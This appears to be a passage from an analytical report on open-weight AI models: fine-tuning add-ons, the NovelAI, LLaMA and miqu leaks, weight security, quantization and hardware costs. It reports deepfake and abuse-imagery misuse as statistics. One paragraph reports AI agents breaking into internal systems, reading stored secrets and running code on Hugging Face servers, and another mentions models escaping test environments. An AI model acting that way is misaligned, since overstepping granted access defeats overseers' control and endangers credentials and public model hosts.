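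Other tests show how heavily the methods draw on pretraining. In a trial on Imagen with five subjects, Ruiz and colleagues left out the word for the kind of subject, such as "dog" or "backpack", and the resemblance score fell from 0.744 to 0.303. Without that word, the model could not apply what it had learned in pretraining about dogs or backpacks in general. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ControlNet's pretrained copy with a simple untrained layer, ControlNet could no longer interpret sketches that came with a vague description or none.

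### Who invented the methods

The basic ideas all came from universities and companies. Textual inversion came from Tel Aviv University and NVIDIA, DreamBooth from Google and Boston University, ControlNet from Stanford, and LoRA from Microsoft, which introduced it in 2021 for language models. Hobbyists and independent developers adapted these ideas and made them easy to use. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) credits Simo Ryu, an independent researcher, with applying LoRA to Stable Diffusion. Researchers also took ideas from users. The ControlNet paper cites a "tiny guide", written by a user called Heathen, to an earlier method of changing the model's style.

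The release mainly changed who could apply the know-how. Most of the ideas did not depend on it. Gal and colleagues worked with the university group's older, weaker public model, Google could have developed DreamBooth on Imagen alone, and LoRA already existed. ControlNet is the most doubtful case, because a university team would have needed some other strong model to copy. But without public weights, hardly anyone outside the large companies could have used DreamBooth on a strong model.

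Free software then lowered the skill required. The most popular early program, by a pseudonymous developer called AUTOMATIC1111, let people generate images, train models and use add-ons by clicking buttons on a web page run from their own computer. Users shared the results on Civitai, a site that opened in November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a count of over 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion there. It also puts the number of text-to-image models on Hugging Face, a general model-sharing site, at over 50,000 around the start of 2025.

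These pieces could be combined. A ControlNet trained on the original model also worked, without retraining, on Comic Diffusion and Protogen, two versions that other people had fine-tuned. So one person's work became more useful as others added theirs, as long as everyone used the same base model.

### What happened when the base model changed

Stability tested that condition in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. It trained the model from scratch, using a different component for reading text and filtering much of the adult material out of the data. Invented words and LoRA add-ons made for version 1 did not work on the new model because they depend on the old model's numbers. Users also complained that 2.0 was worse at people and at artists' styles. Stability released version 2.1 within weeks, with a changed filter setting, but much of the community stayed with version 1.5, released in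 October.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from attachment to existing add-ons and how much from dislike of the new model. The attachment lasted. Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years after its release. That figure isn't the number of users, because automated downloads inflate it.

People did move when a new model was clearly better. SDXL, which Stability released in July 2023, made pictures with four times as many pixels and became the second standard base. Stable Diffusion 3 did badly in June 2024. Its first open version often produced deformed bodies, and its licence terms led Civitai to suspend models based on it.

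Two months later, Black Forest Labs, which Rombach, Esser and other former Stability researchers had founded, released FLUX. By December 2024, when FLUX had been out for just over four months, Hawkins and colleagues counted 3,072 FLUX add-ons on Civitai with at least 250 downloads each, against 7,119 for the whole Stable Diffusion family. The ratio is rough because the count covers only add-ons with the base model's name in the title. Alibaba added another candidate in August 2025 with Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion weights and a licence that permits commercial use.

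Users could apply their know-how to each new base model, but they had to retrain their add-ons. When Stability's releases disappointed them, they could switch because another well-funded company was giving a model away.

### Harms

The same methods let people make pictures of real individuals without consent. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for this purpose, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. In a closer check of 2,083 variants, 96% depicted women. Some targets were private or little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The study counts variants and downloads, but nobody knows how many pictures people made with the variants or how many were sexual, though the labels on many variants suggest sexual use.

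Upload records show that making such variants took little skill. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded them, about half uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. FLUX, a better base model, made misuse easier along with other uses. Uploads jumped when it appeared in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December.

Rules on the sharing sites probably matter too. Hawkins and colleagues classed 11 of 3,872 Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face as deepfake models, compared with 799 of 7,119 on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited depictions without consent, whereas Civitai's policy at the time was less strict. The samples differ, however, because the Civitai one contains only LoRA add-ons. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but the ban didn't remove copies already on users' computers.

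Child sexual abuse imagery is the gravest harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing it synthetically. The paper relies partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks and removes such material. Civitai told the child-protection group Thorn that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for this purpose.

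### Why language models may behave differently

If Stability had kept Stable Diffusion closed, outsiders could soon have trained a replacement. Clark reports that the start-up Mosaic trained a comparable model for $160,000 a few months after the original, and for under $50,000 by May 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar Diffusion Training from Scratch on a Micro Budget* later brought the cost of a competitive image model down to $1,890. That run benefited greatly from synthetic pictures made by existing image models, so it partly depended on earlier releases. Still, a team with $1 million could have afforded even the original training run, whereas training a leading language model costs far more than that.

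Model size also matters. Stable Diffusion fitted on a gaming graphics card, so many hobbyists could use it as soon as it was released. The open language model Kimi K3 is roughly 2,800 times as large, so few hobbyists can use it without a hosting service.

The enhancements also differ in kind. Teaching an image model to draw a particular dog or use a new style takes a few pictures, and the user can see at a glance whether it worked. Repairing a large program takes many correct steps in a row, which a weak language model may never complete. Stable Diffusion is therefore a better guide to what people do with small language models, particularly to add a style or a narrow skill, than to what they could do with the largest ones.

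## Look at what leaked weights changed: NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion deliberately, but in three other cases weights became public without the owner's consent: an anime image model from the company NovelAI in October 2022, Meta's LLaMA language models in March 2023, and miqu, a language model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Leaks are useful evidence because they are sudden. If outsiders can do something within days of a leak that they couldn't do before, they probably already had the know-how and lacked the model.

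### NovelAI: the leak of an enhancement

NovelAI opened its image service on 3 October 2022, and hackers leaked the model and its training code three days later, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone with a suitable computer could then make for free the pictures that subscribers paid $10 to $25 a month for.

NovelAI had made the leaked model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had been public for six weeks, on a large collection of anime pictures. Outsiders already had the base model but lacked NovelAI's data, computing power and recipe. There was also a free anime version of Stable Diffusion called Waifu Diffusion. Users generally preferred NovelAI's pictures, though no common benchmark shows by how much.

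NovelAI also published much of its method. Its post *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion* explains that cropping training pictures to squares cuts off heads and feet, so a picture labelled "crown" may no longer show one. The company instead sorted its pictures into groups by shape and trained on one group at a time, which usually cut fewer than 32 pixels from a picture. It also tripled the maximum description length to 225 tokens and built small add-on networks that steer the model without changing its weights. Within days of the leak, AUTOMATIC1111's free program could load the leaked add-ons.

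Users then averaged the leaked model with others, and the merged models spread further than the original. The best known was Anything V3, which many users believed to contain the leak. Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, sent takedown notices in November 2022. A Hugging Face post about Anything V3 reproduces some of them, including a request for Google to remove an online notebook that distributed the leaked files.

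Merging also hid where a model came from. In a Hugging Face discussion of one merged model, a user asked whether it contained the leak. The model's author replied that it might, but could not say for sure, having forgotten which models had gone into it. Software can now answer such questions in some cases. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, about 1 or 2% of the file. Given samples W₁ to Wₙ from possible parent models, it looks for the shares α₁ to αₙ that bring

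α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + αₙWₙ

as close as possible to the merged weights. This can help an owner prove that someone used a leaked model, but it can't recall the copies.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong used the leak as a natural experiment. On Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission artists, they compared drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpapers, which it was unlikely to do well. They report that the leak lowered the average price of character drawings by 64% and raised orders by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures cannot all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would reduce revenue by 20%. They mistakenly read coefficients for logarithms as percentages. A coefficient b means a change of eᵇ − 1, so their estimates amount to a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue.

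Artists who had joined before the leak still won 97% of the orders. The study compares one affected market with only one other market, so it can't rule out other causes, such as the other image models that spread that winter.

The leaked model stayed useful for more than a year, mostly through merged models. Free anime models built on SDXL overtook it around the start of 2024. NovelAI had also moved to SDXL, as Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*. In August 2024, 22 months after hackers leaked the old model's weights, NovelAI published them for research and personal use.

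### LLaMA: the leak of a base model

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as four base models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for access, but the licence ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted the files on an online forum, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind that the public had obtained so far.

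Meta's paper on LLaMA gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%.

| Model | Weights | Access before the leak | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Free download | 33.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | Free download | 55.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | API | 43.9 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | Approved researchers | 46.9 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | Approved researchers | 63.4 |

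The largest LLaMA was 8 points ahead of Flan-T5. But Google had tuned Flan-T5 on question-answering tasks, and it was poor at writing long texts. No raw base model that anyone could download came close to LLaMA.

By 14 March, 11 days after the leak, outsiders had used the free program llama.cpp to run a LLaMA model on an old Pixel 5 phone at one second per token. Willison recorded this that week in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. He considered the lack of instruction training LLaMA's biggest weakness, and a Stanford team had just shown that fixing it was cheap.

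Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made *Alpaca* by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $600. OpenAI's closed model text-davinci-003 generated the examples from 175 written by people, for under $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost under $100. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to pretrain the same LLaMA model, or roughly $165,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the enhancement cost less than 0.4% as much. The enhancement also required two strong models, LLaMA as the base and OpenAI's model to write the examples.

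Five team members compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test covered only single exchanges, and the judges had built Alpaca. The team later closed its public demonstration because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but other people could still use the method.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They used GPT-4 to score the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation unscientific. A confident style can sway GPT-4's scores as much as it swayed the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation study.

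Alpaca-LoRA is a better example of what the leak made possible than Alpaca and Vicuna, which are often cited. Within days of Alpaca's release, the developer Eric Wang produced a similar model by training a LoRA add-on for a few hours on one gaming graphics card. Hobbyists could repeat this at home because they had the leaked weights. Alpaca and Vicuna came from universities, whose researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, so both might well have appeared without the leak.

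### "We Have No Moat"

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published an internal memo by a Google engineer under the title *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The memo listed the LLaMA projects week by week and argued that cheap fine-tuning, especially LoRA, let outsiders improve small models faster than Google could improve large ones. It predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Its evidence that the gap was closing included the score GPT-4 gave Vicuna.

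The memo was right that enhancements would spread quickly and that small models would become much more useful, but it underestimated the importance of pretraining. GPT-4 stayed ahead of open models for more than a year, and $300 fine-tuning runs failed to close the gap. Llama 3.1 reached about the same level in July 2024, but it had 405 billion weights, and Meta had the enormous budget needed to pretrain it on some 16,000 H100 chips.

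For most users, the leaked LLaMA became redundant long before that. Guzman (2023) reported in Fortune that the leak had not put Meta off open research. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for free download with a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### miqu: the leak of a compressed copy

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded miqu, a model with 70 billion weights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it came from his company. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and called the leaked file a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the original by training Llama 2 further, and finished it in September 2023.

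The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. It was less clear whether miqu beat all free models. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of developers' online discussions, gives its MMLU score as 74. That was above Llama 2's 69, so Mistral's extra training had helped, but below the 77 scored by Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which had been free since November 2023.

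Whoever leaked miqu released only quantized versions, in which the weights are rounded to save space. The largest leaked file was about 49 gigabytes, while 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would take up 140. If a weight is 0.137 and the compressed format allows only values such as 0.12 and 0.14, the file stores 0.14. Software can convert that number back to 16 bits, but it cannot recover the original 0.137.

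Mistral's decision to hand out only a compressed copy therefore kept the exact model private and probably made the leaked version slightly worse. People could still run miqu, and the compression hardly slowed further work. Developers soon expanded the file to 16 bits, the form that training and merging programs expect, and made fine-tuned and merged versions from it. The lack of a licence was a bigger obstacle for companies, which could not lawfully build products on the model, but hobbyists mostly ignored it. In April 2024, less than three months after the leak, Meta released Llama 3, whose 70-billion-weight version scored about 80 on MMLU.

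### Whether access had been the binding constraint

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Anime version of Stable Diffusion, with training code | Four base models | Quantized model built on Llama 2 |
| Lead over free models | Clear for anime, none in general | Large | Small and uneven |
| First use by outsiders | Days | Days | Days |
| Cost of enhancements | Almost nothing for merging | $100 to $600 | Almost nothing for merging |
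| What made it redundant | Anime models based on SDXL | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| Time until then | About 15 months | 4½ months | Under 3 months |

In all three cases people used the weights within days, which suggests they had the skills and had been waiting for a model. But the same methods were already spreading on weaker open models, so perhaps the leaks only moved existing work to better models.

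A test of this objection came in March 2023, when the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that had been freely available since June 2021, on Alpaca's examples. After about half an hour of training on one machine, the new model, Dolly, followed instructions and could hold a simple conversation. During the 21 months GPT-J had been available, making something like Dolly had required training examples but not a leak. Those examples became cheap only after OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and researchers published a way to generate examples with such a model a month later.

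The objection is therefore right about chat style, where the recipe was the missing input, but wrong about knowledge and reasoning. Databricks did not claim that Dolly matched the best models, and Gudibande and colleagues found that better base models improved factual accuracy far more than extra chat data did. A hobbyist who wanted a capable model at home in February 2023 lacked the weights, and fine-tuning GPT-J would not have made up for that.

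The NovelAI and miqu leaks are weaker evidence about access to base models, because outsiders already had Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. Each leak gave them the results of further training by a company with more data, computing power and know-how. Only the LLaMA leak gave the public a much stronger base model than it had before, so the case that access is the binding constraint rests mainly on that leak. Even then, the constraint lasted only until Meta chose to release a successor.

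### Leaks and thefts in 2025 and 2026

The clearest documented exposure of weights in these two years happened at Fireworks AI, the hosting company that Cursor used for RL training. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026 and linked it to a financially motivated criminal group. In the second, on 24 October, intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

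*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company admitted the exposure of "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a small number of accounts. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese site DoNews, says the exposed material included the weights of unfinished models. Neither report mentions anyone publishing or using these weights. Customers often use Fireworks to adapt open-weight models, so the intruders may have obtained enhancements of base models that they could already download.

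Other criminals steal access to a model rather than its weights. In "LLMjacking", they steal a company's access keys and resell them, and the company pays the bill. Greig cites Google's security researchers, who saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some victims. A stolen key is more useful than stolen weights to a buyer whose hardware can't run the model.

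Outsiders also used Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), they guessed its online address using data from a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and access that one of them had through contract work. They did not take the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the US agencies' accusations against six Chinese companies in September 2026 likewise concerned distillation from model outputs.

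Some thefts of model weights may never have been made public. KQED, writing about models that broke out of their test environments, notes that no current rule requires AI developers to disclose such incidents publicly. A company that lost its weights would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a state that stole them would have no reason to publish them.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

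The usual standard for weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
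|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, with the target as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

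An employee of a Mistral customer leaked miqu, and LLaMA leaked after Meta had shared it with many approved researchers. Better defences at Mistral or Meta would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had already handed over the files. RAND's levels mainly concern developers that keep the weights to themselves. One useful measure for them is to limit how fast data can leave their systems. A file of 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, takes about three hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, it takes 130 days, which gives the defenders time to notice.

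The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories don't publish which security level they meet and that some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop criminal groups but not state attackers or the most sophisticated insiders, which probably puts those protections between SL2 and SL3. Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching SL5 would take years of work and government help.

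Recent incidents don't suggest that the leaders are far above that. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same agents ran code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, the main host of open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with public models. If they had, many people might have unknowingly downloaded altered weights.

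Know-how is even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says an important method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and counts 44 ways to steal such knowledge. In 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, but apparently didn't obtain any algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its scaffold Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that developers had copied and analysed the code within hours. They could study the scaffold in full, but still had to pay Anthropic to run it with Claude.

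## Check whether the actor can run the weights

An actor who downloads Kimi K3 has only a file of numbers. To generate text, a program must load those numbers into memory and use them to calculate each token. The actor therefore needs enough memory, memory that is fast enough, and software that can read the file.

### How much memory a model takes

If a model has N weights stored at b bits each, the weights fill

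N × b / 8 bytes

and the program needs working memory on top of that.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | 24-gigabyte gaming cards to hold the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 2,080 GB | 520 GB | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 59 |

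Real files are somewhat larger. Kimi K3's is 1,560 GB, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models. The file is larger because Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits but the rest at 16, and the 4-bit format includes some extra numbers.

Working memory grows with the length of the text, because the program keeps intermediate results for every token so far. For Llama 3.1 70B, these take about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 3.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up.

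### How quantization works

Quantization shrinks the file by rounding. A simple 4-bit version goes like this:

1. Split the weights into blocks of, say, 128.
2. Divide the largest weight in the block by 7 to get the block's scale, s.
3. Replace each weight w by the whole number q nearest to w/s. Four bits can store 16 values, from −8 to 7.
4. When the model runs, multiply back to get s × q.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.21, s is 0.03. A weight of 0.10 is stored as 3 and becomes 0.09 when the model runs. Two bits allow only four values, from −2 to 1, so s has to be 0.21 and the same weight is rounded to 0. Blocks are kept small because one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block.

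Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, reduce the error caused by rounding by running sample text through the model, without retraining it. GPTQ rounds a layer one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the layer's unrounded weights to cancel as much of the error in the layer's output as possible. AWQ finds the weights that get multiplied by the largest inputs, since errors there do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which makes the rounding error smaller without otherwise changing the result.

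### What rounding costs

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that 8-bit storage and the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ largely preserve accuracy. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, also measured how much the models write before they answer. The table gives average scores on six reasoning benchmarks, in per cent, and the change in reasoning length.

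| Storage | Qwen3-4B, score | Qwen3-4B, length | Qwen3-30B, score | Qwen3-30B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5 | – | 74.8 | – |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 61.2 | +43% | 75.6 | +43% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6 | +12% | 74.6 | +4% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2 | +8% | 74.1 | +14% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1 | +49% | 74.7 | +19% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7 | +276% | 68.4 | +33% |

With at most 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a point or two mean little, but the longer reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. On one benchmark, 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit original took 285, even though the 4-bit software produces each token faster.

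Small models break down when their weights are rounded to 2 bits. With GPTQ rounding, Qwen3-4B solved only 4.8% of the competition problems in MATH-500, according to *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026). Extra training with the rounding applied, so that the model could adapt to it, raised the score to 78.3%. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 2-bit models repeat themselves and run out of their token allowance. This happens often with Qwen3-8B and much less often with Qwen3-32B.

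Know-how can partly make up for limited memory. *Right On Q* (2026) trains a 2-bit model on reasoning that the same 2-bit model generated. This gave Qwen3-4B a higher average at 2 bits than any competing method gave Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size.

Kimi K3 leaves less room for compression because Moonshot already released it at 4 bits. Unsloth's smallest version is 594 GB and averages 1.7 bits per weight, though Unsloth labels it 1-bit. Its top choice for the next token matches the original's 79% of the time, and an 861 GB version reaches 90%. These figures are for single tokens, and an agent that writes thousands of them has many chances to make a mistake. Unsloth reports no scores for the compressed versions on real tasks.

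Skill in compression matters a great deal at this level. Unsloth tested someone else's 619 GB file and found a perplexity of 54.6, compared with 2.6 for its own smaller file and 1.5 for the original. A perplexity of 2.6 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens. Unsloth picked the comparison to promote its own work, but the difference is huge. A hobbyist doesn't need this skill, since the better file is free to download.

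### Fine-tuning on one card

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary full fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction in which to change it, and 8 for two running averages that steady the changes. A model with 65 billion weights needs about 780 GB.

QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines quantization with a LoRA add-on. It stores the frozen base model at 4 bits and trains only the add-on, at 16 bits. During training, the software expands each layer to 16 bits when needed, then discards the expanded copy. The base model takes 32.5 GB instead of 780 GB, so training fits on one 48 GB professional card. By the same arithmetic, a model with 8 billion weights drops from 96 GB to about 4 GB, plus the add-on and working memory. This fits on a gaming card.

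Methods that change every weight need much more memory than running the model does. Kimi K2.5 takes about 520 GB to run, but full fine-tuning at 12 bytes per weight would take 12.5 TB.

### Free software, and models that use only part of their weights

Running a model at home now takes little skill if the model fits in memory. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. Its file format, GGUF, puts the weights, vocabulary and settings in one file, and miqu's leaked files used it too. Different parts of a model can be stored at different precision. One GGUF version of DeepSeek V4 Flash stores most of its 284 billion weights at about 2 bits each and the most sensitive parts at 8, for a total of 81 GB. Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single command, while LM Studio and Unsloth's desktop program do it through a graphical interface.

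If a model is too large for the graphics card, llama.cpp can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. That memory is slower, and speed matters because the program has to read every weight it uses for every token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model consists mostly of many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to the user post *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. The graphics card can hold the parts used for every token, and ordinary memory can hold the experts.

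| Model | Weights used per token | Machine | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model with 70 billion weights, 4 bits | 70 billion | Apple laptop with 128 GB | 8 to 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | The same laptop | 40 to 60 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 billion | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Server with B200 data-centre chips | About 20 |

The laptop figures come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face. Willison (2025) reports the Mac Studio result, which the Apple developer Awni Hannun obtained. Unsloth gives the speed for Kimi K3.

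The user post suggests running Kimi K3 on an old two-processor server with 16 channels of memory plus a graphics card. That memory delivers at best about 410 GB per second. Generating each token requires reading at least 52 GB of weights, so the server can generate at most about 8 tokens per second if nearly all the weights are in ordinary memory. Long prompts are also a problem because their tokens together use most of the experts.

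An actor can even leave most of the model on disk. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that slowly runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 GB of memory. If Kimi K3 had to read everything from a fast drive at 7 GB per second, each token would take over 7 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours, which is enough for a demonstration but too slow for an agent.

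### How far consumer hardware lags the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the benchmark. The card was the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, since benchmark scores tend to overstate how capable small models are.

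In the newest comparison with a dated frontier model, from April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B scored about as high as GPT-5, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, so the lag was still within Epoch AI's range. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag of the best open models of any size at four months. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that being limited to one gaming card adds roughly four months to the lag.

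*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score on Artificial Analysis' index among models for a 128-gigabyte laptop rose from 10 to 47 in two years, with no increase in the laptop's memory. This does not mean the models became 4.7 times as intelligent, because the index is not that kind of scale. The scores are also for uncompressed models, which usually do slightly better than the copies that fit on a laptop. Later scores use a different scale. On the December 2026 version, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a new model with 15 billion weights, leads its size class with only 11 points, according to Artificial Analysis' article on the model (2026).

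Small models are improving because developers get more capability from each weight. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a modest average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. A study of 51 base models found almost the same rate, with the number of weights needed for a given score halving every three and a half months. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, uses that study to predict that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, by late 2027. Osman runs a company that sells local AI, but the prediction allows more time than the study's trend implies. Going from GLM-5.2's 372 GB at 4 bits to 24 GB would take four halvings, or 14 months. The trend is less certain for long agent tasks, because the study used older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs.

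For everyday questions, the lag may hardly matter. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared the best local models with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, on real chat requests. The local models' answers were at least as good 78% of the time in August 2025, up from 28% in April 2024.

### Renting what the actor cannot own

With trillion-weight releases, hardware rather than access to weights now limits who can run the largest models at home. Even Unsloth's smallest Kimi K3 file needs 610 GB of memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 GB, slightly less than the full file. A server with eight of the larger B300 chips can run the model, according to *Kimi K3* by Vast.ai, which rents out such hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many customers, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Moonshot itself ran short of hardware and stopped taking new subscribers three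 days after it unveiled Kimi K3, Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

An actor can rent the hardware instead of buying it, but a server used by one person wastes most of its capacity. If a B300 chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour. At 20 tokens per second, one user gets 72,000 tokens an hour, which works out to about $560 per million. Unsloth reports a total of over 120 tokens per second when the server handles several requests at once, which lowers the cost to about $90 per million. The cost falls because the server reads each weight once and uses it for several answers. A hosting company with thousands of customers and better software can lower the cost much further, and can then sell access by the token.

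Hosted inference removes most of the hardware constraint for actors who only want to use a large open model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score also falls five- to tenfold a year. But the actor still has to send its data to the host, and methods that change every weight still require a large cluster. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such case, in which Cursor trained all of Kimi K2.5's weights on B300 chips. Cursor had chosen that model partly for how efficiently it would run.

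### What the three actors can run

The hobbyist's 24 GB card can hold Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits, with about 9 GB left for text, and can fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights using QLoRA. The card is enough for sorting letters but may be too small for repairing a large program, because the strongest free models won't fit on it. The hobbyist can instead pay a host to run one of those models for the few million tokens the job takes.

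At $5 per chip-hour, the team with $1 million would spend $350,000 to run one eight-chip server all year. That is too much for occasional use, so the team should use hosted inference for Kimi K3 and rent a server only when confidential data or deep changes to the model require it. The team can run a smaller model, such as the 81 GB DeepSeek V4 Flash, on a machine it owns.

The company that spends $150 million a year on computing could rent the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for about $2.8 million, less than 2% of its budget. It can run any existing open model and still have most of its budget left to improve one.

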